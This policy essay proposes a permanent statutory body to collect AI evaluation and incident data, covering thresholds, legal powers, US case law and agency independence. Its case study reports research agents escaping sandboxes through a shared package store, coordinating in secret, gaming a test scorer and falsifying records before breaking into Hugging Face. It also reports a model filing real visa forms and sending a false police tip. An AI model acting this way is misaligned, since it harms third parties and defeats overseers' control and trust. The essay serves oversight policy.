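# Designing a permanent statutory body that collects AI evaluation and incident data from developers

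## What the body would do, and who collects the data now

A collecting body for artificial intelligence is a permanent public institution, created by statute, that receives the results of tests on AI models and reports of their failures from the companies that build them. Governments have long run such bodies in other fields. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, requires energy companies to answer its surveys and publishes the figures. The idea is newer in AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models, mostly in private, and until recently they alone decided which results and failures to disclose.

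The body would have three defining tasks. It would compel companies to provide data, so that they cannot report only good news. It would revise what it asks for, because a test that separated strong models from weak ones last year may no longer do so. It would also keep its figures valid even after companies learn that officials, customers and rivals read them. This third task is the easiest to neglect, because an agency can collect data and update its requests for years without knowing whether its figures are valid.

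### Neighbouring institutions

Unlike a licensing regulator, a collecting body does not decide whether a product may go on sale, though a regulator may well rely on its data. Companies are much more tempted to inflate a score that decides a licence than one that goes into a statistical series.

A collecting body handles many events, recording them in a common form so that people can count and compare them. An accident investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines a single event in more depth to find its causes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants something similar for AI. The Decoder lists what such an inquiry would have to establish: which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, whether the system deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR concedes that a full inquiry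 could take weeks or months.

Voluntary testing institutes run their own tests on models that developers choose to share. Their findings can be first-rate. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). But developers can stop sharing their models if they dislike the arrangement.

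Public incident databases also collect data, largely from press reports. The AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Schwab and colleagues treat the count as a sign of a rising trend, not a complete record. That seems right, because more failures, more use of AI and more reporters covering it would all raise the count, and an incident enters the database only after somebody outside the company notices it.

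### The basic terms

A covered developer is a company legally required to report, usually because of its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue or spending. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for one at 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a figure. That definition will stay current for longer but leaves companies less certain whether the rules cover them. A reporting threshold is a line that determines which companies must report or which events they must report. Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

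An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards hold it back. An evaluation record is the result together with the conditions that produced it. The ExploitGym test shows why a record needs those conditions. In it, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks before July 2026. At least one model had solved each of the other 700, or 78 percent. Besides that figure, a proper record would include which model solved each task and in how many attempts, how much reasoning effort each run used, and how the scorer worked. It would also note that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that some tasks may have no solution. The scorer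 matters because OpenAI's version checked for the correct flag but not for how the model had obtained it. Agents could work the flag out from code that anyone can read online, so a model could pass without breaking into the software.

Measurement validity is how well a figure reflects the property it should measure, and the shortcut lowers it. Gaming means raising a figure without improving that property. Companies can do this, for instance by training a model on the test's own questions; in ExploitGym the models tried gaming without being told to. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Some ExploitGym agents read the published paper about the test and planned around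 the scorer they expected. A held-out test keeps its items away from developers and out of training data. A back-check independently repeats a measurement on a random sample to check whether the reported figure was true.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or was compromised by an attacker, though the exact definition varies by law. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a useful example. Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been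 compromised. Anthropic told the government itself and disclosed the episode in October. This account includes most of what an incident report needs: the task, how the model departed from it, the dates, the consequence and who told whom.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers run most of the tests, see most of the failures and choose what to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry and named pre-deployment testing and safety practices among the areas where outsiders lack information. A year later, an incident at OpenAI showed how long outsiders can go without learning what a developer knows.

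In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. Agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a request for it in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. Other agents began leaving notes there too. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

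Two more warnings followed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, and the next day OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

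Agents were back on the internet by July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, using credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its own systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, said the company did not know which model was behind it, and said it had been reported to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data.

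The investigation that explained the attack began only on July 19, after a security alert. On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and saw that credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21 and promised a technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies' announcements came five days apart. Fortune (2026) noted that three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions about it.

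Most of the rest came out in August, some in an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference and the bulk on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, came out the same day. It found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be after clues to how the scorer worked rather than the answer keys. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained records that agents had falsified.

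Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist had unusually deep access for this inquiry. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, without payment, and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the range of dates, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The inquiry did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, relies on OpenAI's word. METR also admits that, while drafting, it weighed the risk that publishing might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to consider that risk.

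Compulsory reporting might not have prevented the break-in, because people can only report what they recognise as worth reporting, and in May and June those who saw the signs did not connect them. But on July 16 Hugging Face would have had somewhere to ask whether any developer had recently lost control of agents in a cybersecurity test, provided that the law covered internal deployment and near misses. That is a large condition. Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses when they compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues.

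Other companies besides OpenAI were late too. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that several AI companies disclosed other breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

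### Who receives what in December 2026

The American government's AI testing centre has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Congress never formally authorised the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, which dates its establishment to late 2024. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A Spanish version of the same story, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*,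 puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and adds that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports.

A newer recipient, closer to the president, is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. CNA reports that on November 12 Michael was still describing progress towards national reporting standards. Federal agencies have separately published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting incidents and near misses.

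| Collector | What it receives | Rests on statute? | Is reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Models and test details that companies agree to share | No | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Access to models for its own tests, by agreement | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Serious-incident reports on the most powerful general-purpose models; evaluation documents on request | Yes, the AI Act | Yes |
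| California, Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes, SB 53 | Yes |
| New York | Safety-incident reports from January 1, 2027 | Yes, the RAISE Act | Not before that date |
| Illinois | Nothing as of June 2025, when a bill on safety protocols and yearly outside audits was pending | Not at that date | Not at that date |
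| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Incident disclosures; reporting standards unfinished in mid-November | No | The Force says so, without a statute behind it |

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing equivalent to the proposed body, because it can receive both evaluation and incident data under a binding law. California requires incident reports but does not receive full evaluation records. The American and British institutes know a good deal about tests, but their access depends on developers' continued cooperation.

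Arrangements elsewhere are even weaker. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 percent of them. As of December 1, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

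## The legal power to demand data

A compulsory reporting scheme has to define who must report and what happens if they refuse, whereas a voluntary one can leave companies to decide whether to take part. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares two American bills on the environmental effects of AI. The 2024 bill would have set up a voluntary system and did not define which data centres it covered. Its 2026 successor covers every AI data centre above 50 megawatts, requires a yearly report to the Environmental Protection Agency and lets the agency penalise an operator whose report is six months overdue. The 2026 bill gives no dollar amount for the penalty.

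Four texts show how legislators have approached the power to demand data from AI developers: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The last is still a bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after the bill's referral to committee that day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By November 18 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

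Trahan is already rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released a section-by-section outline that would let stricter state laws stand. The July text would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The thresholds and penalties given here are therefore those in the July text, the only ones published.

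### Who has to report

Most drafters start with training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it leaves less room for argument than a word such as "powerful". Drafters then usually use revenue or spending to determine which developers carry the heavier duties.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is a very large frontier developer if, over the same period, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Spending counts whether it is expensed or capitalised, so a company cannot move down a tier by changing how it accounts for that spending.

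Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

The spending test partly fixes a weakness in an earlier draft. In June the same two sponsors proposed to cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). California and New York use the same revenue figure for their heavier duties. A company funded by investors could spend billions on training without ever reaching that figure. The fix is only partial because the July text requires both revenue and spending. A company that spent $10 billion in three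 years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no registration.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed framework, which would cover developers of very large models if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For a body that collects data, requiring developers to meet only one threshold is better than requiring both, because meeting either one is a good reason to want a developer's data. High revenue suggests that many people use a company's models, and high spending suggests that it may be building something stronger.

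The July text mistakenly refers to its own definitions by letter, although they are numbered. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but every duty and penalty in the bill depends on those definitions, so a company facing a large fine could cite the error in its defense.

### Two models on either side of the line

A compute threshold can cover one model and exclude another that performs equally well. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Suppose two developers each build a model with 500 billion parameters. Developer A trains on 37 trillion tokens and uses 1.11 × 10^26 operations. Developer B trains on 30 trillion better-chosen tokens and uses 9 × 10^25. Both models score the same on every test of dangerous capabilities.

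Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, A has to report and B does not, assuming B has no other model above the compute threshold. B's revenue makes no difference, because the financial tests apply only to companies that have already passed the compute test.

B might still cross the line later. The FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, as SB 53 does, so another 1.1 × 10^25 operations of such training would bring B in, possibly months after release. If B stays below, though, the government cannot bring it in by moving the line, because the bill allows officials only to raise the thresholds. This is hard to square with the bill's own criteria. They tell officials to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute and would therefore usually argue for a lower line. (How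 often to review a threshold is a separate matter, for the section on revising what developers must report.)

The AI Act deals with B in two ways. First, its threshold is 10^25 operations, so both models are far above it. Second, and more importantly, a model above the threshold is only presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring the stricter duties. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. New York's legislature tried another remedy in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate its outputs, if that training cost more than $5 million in compute.

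Designation gives companies less certainty and gives officials discretion that they could misuse. It still seems the best option, because no single numerical threshold will track capability for long. But officials can designate B only if they know how capable its model is, and B does not have to tell them. A statute could therefore add a lower threshold, above which a developer would only have to notify the body that a model exists, estimate its compute and submit scores on a short set of standard tests. The full duties would apply only if those scores justified them.

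### Routine returns and one-off orders

A routine return covers the same items on a schedule, which makes a statistical series possible. The American texts rely on such returns. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same at federal level. The bill would also let the responsible official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, add items to incident reports by regulation, so the list of questions could grow without a new act of Congress.

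A one-off order lets the body put an unanticipated question to every covered developer at once. For example, no regular quarterly form would have included a question about whose agents were running outside their developer's control in the week of the Hugging Face break-in.

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the Act, including evaluation results, and any further information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the formal request is sent. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The Commission gained its enforcement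 powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and issued its first binding requests that month.

Article 91 allows the Commission to request only the information it needs to assess compliance, except when a request supports the Act's panel of independent scientists. A request made purely to measure an industry-wide trend would fit badly within those limits, so a statute for a collecting body should list measurement among its purposes.

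SB 53 contains no equivalent of Article 91. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, but indirectly. The Under Secretary may at any time order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment from a licensed outside organisation to reproduce earlier findings, check that the company has fixed a problem, or track a change in risk after an incident. This means the government does not need to hire a large technical staff, but the process is slow if officials want one fact from ten companies, and it does not cover the two lower tiers.

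### Access to models and staff

Documents show only what a developer chose to write down, so checking them requires running the model or talking to the people who ran it.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The article gives no express right to interview the model's engineers.

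The FRONTIER Act would also require a very large developer to give its outside assessor timely access to personnel, as well as to unredacted materials, records and systems. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the assessor would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. METR and Redwood Research had no such rights when they investigated OpenAI.

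But these rights belong to a firm that the developer selects and hires, and the government gets the results second-hand. It can see the unredacted assessment and supporting materials on request. The text is unclear about which version of a large developer's yearly audit officials receive, because one clause entitles them to a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The Senate may take a more direct approach. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October would have both government and independent experts test models continuously, and would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

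The body needs a right to access models directly, even if it seldom uses it. Outside assessors can carry out most assessments, but the body cannot judge the quality of their work if it can never run the model itself.

### Truthfulness, records and penalties

The texts differ on how much fault is needed to hold a developer liable for a wrong answer. The AI Act allows fines for developers that "intentionally or negligently" supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements, with a similar excuse. Its ban covers only the public report that accompanies a new model, not incident reports or the quarterly summaries on internal use. The general federal crime of lying to the government would still apply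 to those, but prosecutors have to show that the person lied knowingly and wilfully.

For a data-collecting agency, careless errors may do more damage than lies. If an employee enters the wrong number of attempts per task, the score cannot be compared with last year's, even though nobody meant to mislead. The European standard suits this problem better. A sensible statute would combine it with a duty to correct errors, no penalty for companies that correct them promptly, and much heavier penalties for deliberate falsehood.

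Record-keeping makes later checking possible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is deployed, plus five years. Very large developers and their assessors would have to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years. None of these duties clearly covers the raw logs of every reported test. METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done only because the transcripts still existed. A statute should expressly require developers to keep the logs and the exact version of the model that produced them.

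| Law or bill | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | Highest penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, for heavier duties | $1 million per violation | A court, in a case brought by the state attorney general |
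| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A court, in a case brought by the state attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, each with revenue and spending tests | $1 million per violation per day | A court, in a case brought by the federal attorney general or a participating state's |

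Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for refusing a request or denying access, as well as for giving a false answer. SB 53 requires smaller companies to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report faces no fine under SB 53.

In the FRONTIER Act, the daily count matters more than the headline figure, since a report that is 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. To register, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, renew it every year and pay a fee. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. If it fails to file, files false information or does not pay, the penalty is $10,000 a day, or $300,000 over 30 days. That is a hundredth of the maximum for a late report, although the government uses registration to learn which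 developers should be reporting. The section on checking that reports are true considers whether any of these sums would deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The attempt to work without a new statute

The US government first tried to collect this data under a law written for another purpose. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

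A president can impose such duties on private companies only if a law authorises it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure industrial supplies for defence. Section 705 of that Act lets the president obtain information needed to administer it, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In late January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports from developers.

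In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would tell the Bureau about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies. The Bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

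Trump left the Defense Production Act in force that day and ended only the order to use it, which took one signature and no vote in Congress. Relying on a law written for another purpose would also have caused problems later. Officials must connect each question to that law's purpose, and it is hard to see how they could have justified questions about, say, a chatbot's effect on teenagers as part of managing the defence industry. The order was a useful stopgap, since Congress had passed nothing and reports were arriving within months. But it lasted less than fifteen months, too short a time to establish a data series.

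Later presidential action has relied on consent. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). Biden's order had introduced the 10^26 threshold as a default until the Commerce Department defined something better. That order is no longer in force, but the threshold now appears in the laws of California and New York and in the FRONTIER Act. It was also in a Utah bill that failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

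### Constitutional limits in the United States

With a statute, the body need not rely on borrowed authority, but developers can still challenge the statute in court. Companies also have protections in Europe. In competition cases, for example, the European Commission cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. This section gives more attention to the American limits because most frontier developers are American and several of the leading cases concern compulsory reports.

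In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission demand that salt producers file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law, provided that the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Drafters can make this generous test easier to pass. Relevance depends on the purposes in the statute, which is another reason to include measurement among them. Each one-off order should name the items, the period and the reason, as Article 91 of the EU AI Act already requires.

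The company also needs a chance to object before it is penalized for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, without a chance for prior review. A penalty of $1 million a day could have a similar effect if it kept accruing while a judge considered an objection, because few companies would dare to object. A clause that pauses the penalty during a good-faith challenge would remove most of this risk.

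**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. It held that government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a service if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and do not unduly burden the speaker.

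*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a limit to that permission. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on, among other things, whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies take positions on politically contested categories. California later agreed not to enforce them. The companies filed the reports with the state's attorney general, who would publish them, so a legislature cannot avoid the problem simply by having companies report to an official.

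The body's choice of questions therefore matters. A refusal rate under stated test conditions is a fact, but whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks is a judgement, and the FRONTIER Act defines its standard for assessments in those terms. The Act would then make a very large developer publish the assessor's findings on the developer's own website. A safer draft would demand measurements, settings and dates, ask for the developer's opinion as little as possible and never in public returns, and have the body publish any judgements under its own name. It would also include a severability clause, so that the rest of the form would stand if a court struck down one question. Some doubt would remain, because *Zauderer* was about advertising and courts have not settled how far it protects a general duty to report to an agency.

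Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in such data are property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them. Whether a company had a claim depended on when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing secrets submitted then could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose the data, so a company that submitted it anyway in return for registration had no such claim.

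The lesson for drafters is to state, before the first return is due, which items the body will publish and when, and to apply any later change only to new submissions. But Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in exchange for its data, whereas a body that only collects data grants no licence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A collecting body should therefore not assume that advance warning is enough. It is legally safer for it to publish scores and counts, and to keep secret the training methods and prompts that a competitor could copy. The section on protecting and publishing the data covers confidentiality law in detail.

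**Less deference to agencies.** For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. In that case, Congress had allowed the government to place observers on fishing boats to collect conservation data, but had not clearly said whether the owners of herring boats like those in the case had to pay the observers' wages. The fisheries agency decided that they did, and the boat owners sued.

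An AI statute will contain many terms that could prompt the same kind of suit. Developers could dispute whether "loss of control" includes an agent that leaves its sandbox but does no harm, or whether training compute includes the operations spent on generating synthetic data. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion expressly, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. The statute should therefore state that the body may define named terms by rule, and list the factors it must weigh. The FRONTIER Act does this for the question of when a change to a model is large enough to require a new report, but not for "loss of control", which it leaves undefined even though the phrase would trigger a duty to report. The statute should also specify who pays for the testers, since the dispute that ended a forty-year-old doctrine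 in *Loper Bright* was over wages.

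## Making the body permanent and independent

A separate statute would have prevented a president from revoking the Biden-era reporting scheme alone, but it would not have guaranteed money, staff or freedom from interference. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office, and it closed that September, although the law that created it is still in the US Code.

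To last, a data-collection body needs income that continues when budgets are cut and a head who can publish unwelcome figures. It also needs specialists, even though they could earn more elsewhere, and outsiders who would complain if the figures stopped.

### Energy, finance and jobs

During the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, American officials relied heavily on the oil industry's own supply figures, which many members of Congress did not trust. When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, it placed the Energy Information Administration (EIA) inside the department but gave the agency's head, the Administrator, two unusual freedoms. The Administrator can collect or analyse data without anyone else's approval within the department, and can publish statistical and forecasting reports without having to get their substance approved by anyone in the federal government. The freedom to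 collect is narrower, because the White House budget office still has to approve survey forms. The president can dismiss the Administrator at any time.

The same law still requires the EIA to collect yearly financial reports from the major energy companies, but the agency dropped that survey after about three decades for lack of money. Congress cut the agency's budget by 14 percent in 2011. In 2025, roughly 100 of its approximately 350 staff left during the Trump administration's job cuts, and it did not publish its international energy outlook that year. The agency's output shrank even though the Administrator's legal freedoms had not changed.

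The Office of Financial Research (OFR) had stronger protection on paper. Congress created it inside the Treasury in 2010, after a crisis in which regulators found they did not know which financial companies owed money to which others. Its director has a six-year term and may testify to Congress without anyone's approval. The office can subpoena data from a financial company if the director finds in writing that the office needs the data and has first coordinated with the company's regulator. A levy on large financial companies funds the office, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

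The levy protected the OFR from Congress, but its host department, the Treasury, still shrank it. The first confirmed director left at the end of 2017, about a year before his term was due to end. In 2018 the Treasury began cutting the budget by roughly a quarter and the staff by about a third. It took the office until 2024 to adopt a rule requiring daily data on one large, poorly understood part of the market for overnight loans.

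The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), founded in 1884, compiles the monthly American jobs and inflation figures. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak hiring in July and revised its figures for May and June down by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Her four-year term did not protect her, because the law lets a commissioner serve it "unless sooner removed". Her career deputy took over, and the staff evidently kept publishing bad news. The next monthly report showed that the economy had lost jobs in June, its first monthly loss since 2020. A dismissal like this may do harm later, if a future commissioner hesitates over a method that would produce worse figures, or if investors stop believing good ones.

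During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, a lapse in funding prevented the household survey for October, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics did recall staff to publish September's inflation figure, because the Social Security Administration needed it to set the following year's benefits. An AI statute could create users who rely on the body's data in a similar way, for example by requiring federal agencies to consult its figures before they buy a model.

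Canada amended its law after a dispute over the census. In 2010 the government made the long census questionnaire voluntary. The chief statistician resigned, saying a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory one. The response rate fell from about 94 percent to 69 percent, and a later government restored the compulsory form. Amendments in 2017 gave the chief statistician authority over methods and a five-year term, with removal only for cause. They also let the chief statistician require a minister to put an order about statistical programmes in writing and publish it before the agency acts on it.

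### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American drafters could copy most of the Canadian clauses, but probably not the protection against dismissal. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but on June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the 1935 decision now protects only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's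 text and history and the Court's precedents allow Congress to limit the grounds for removal.

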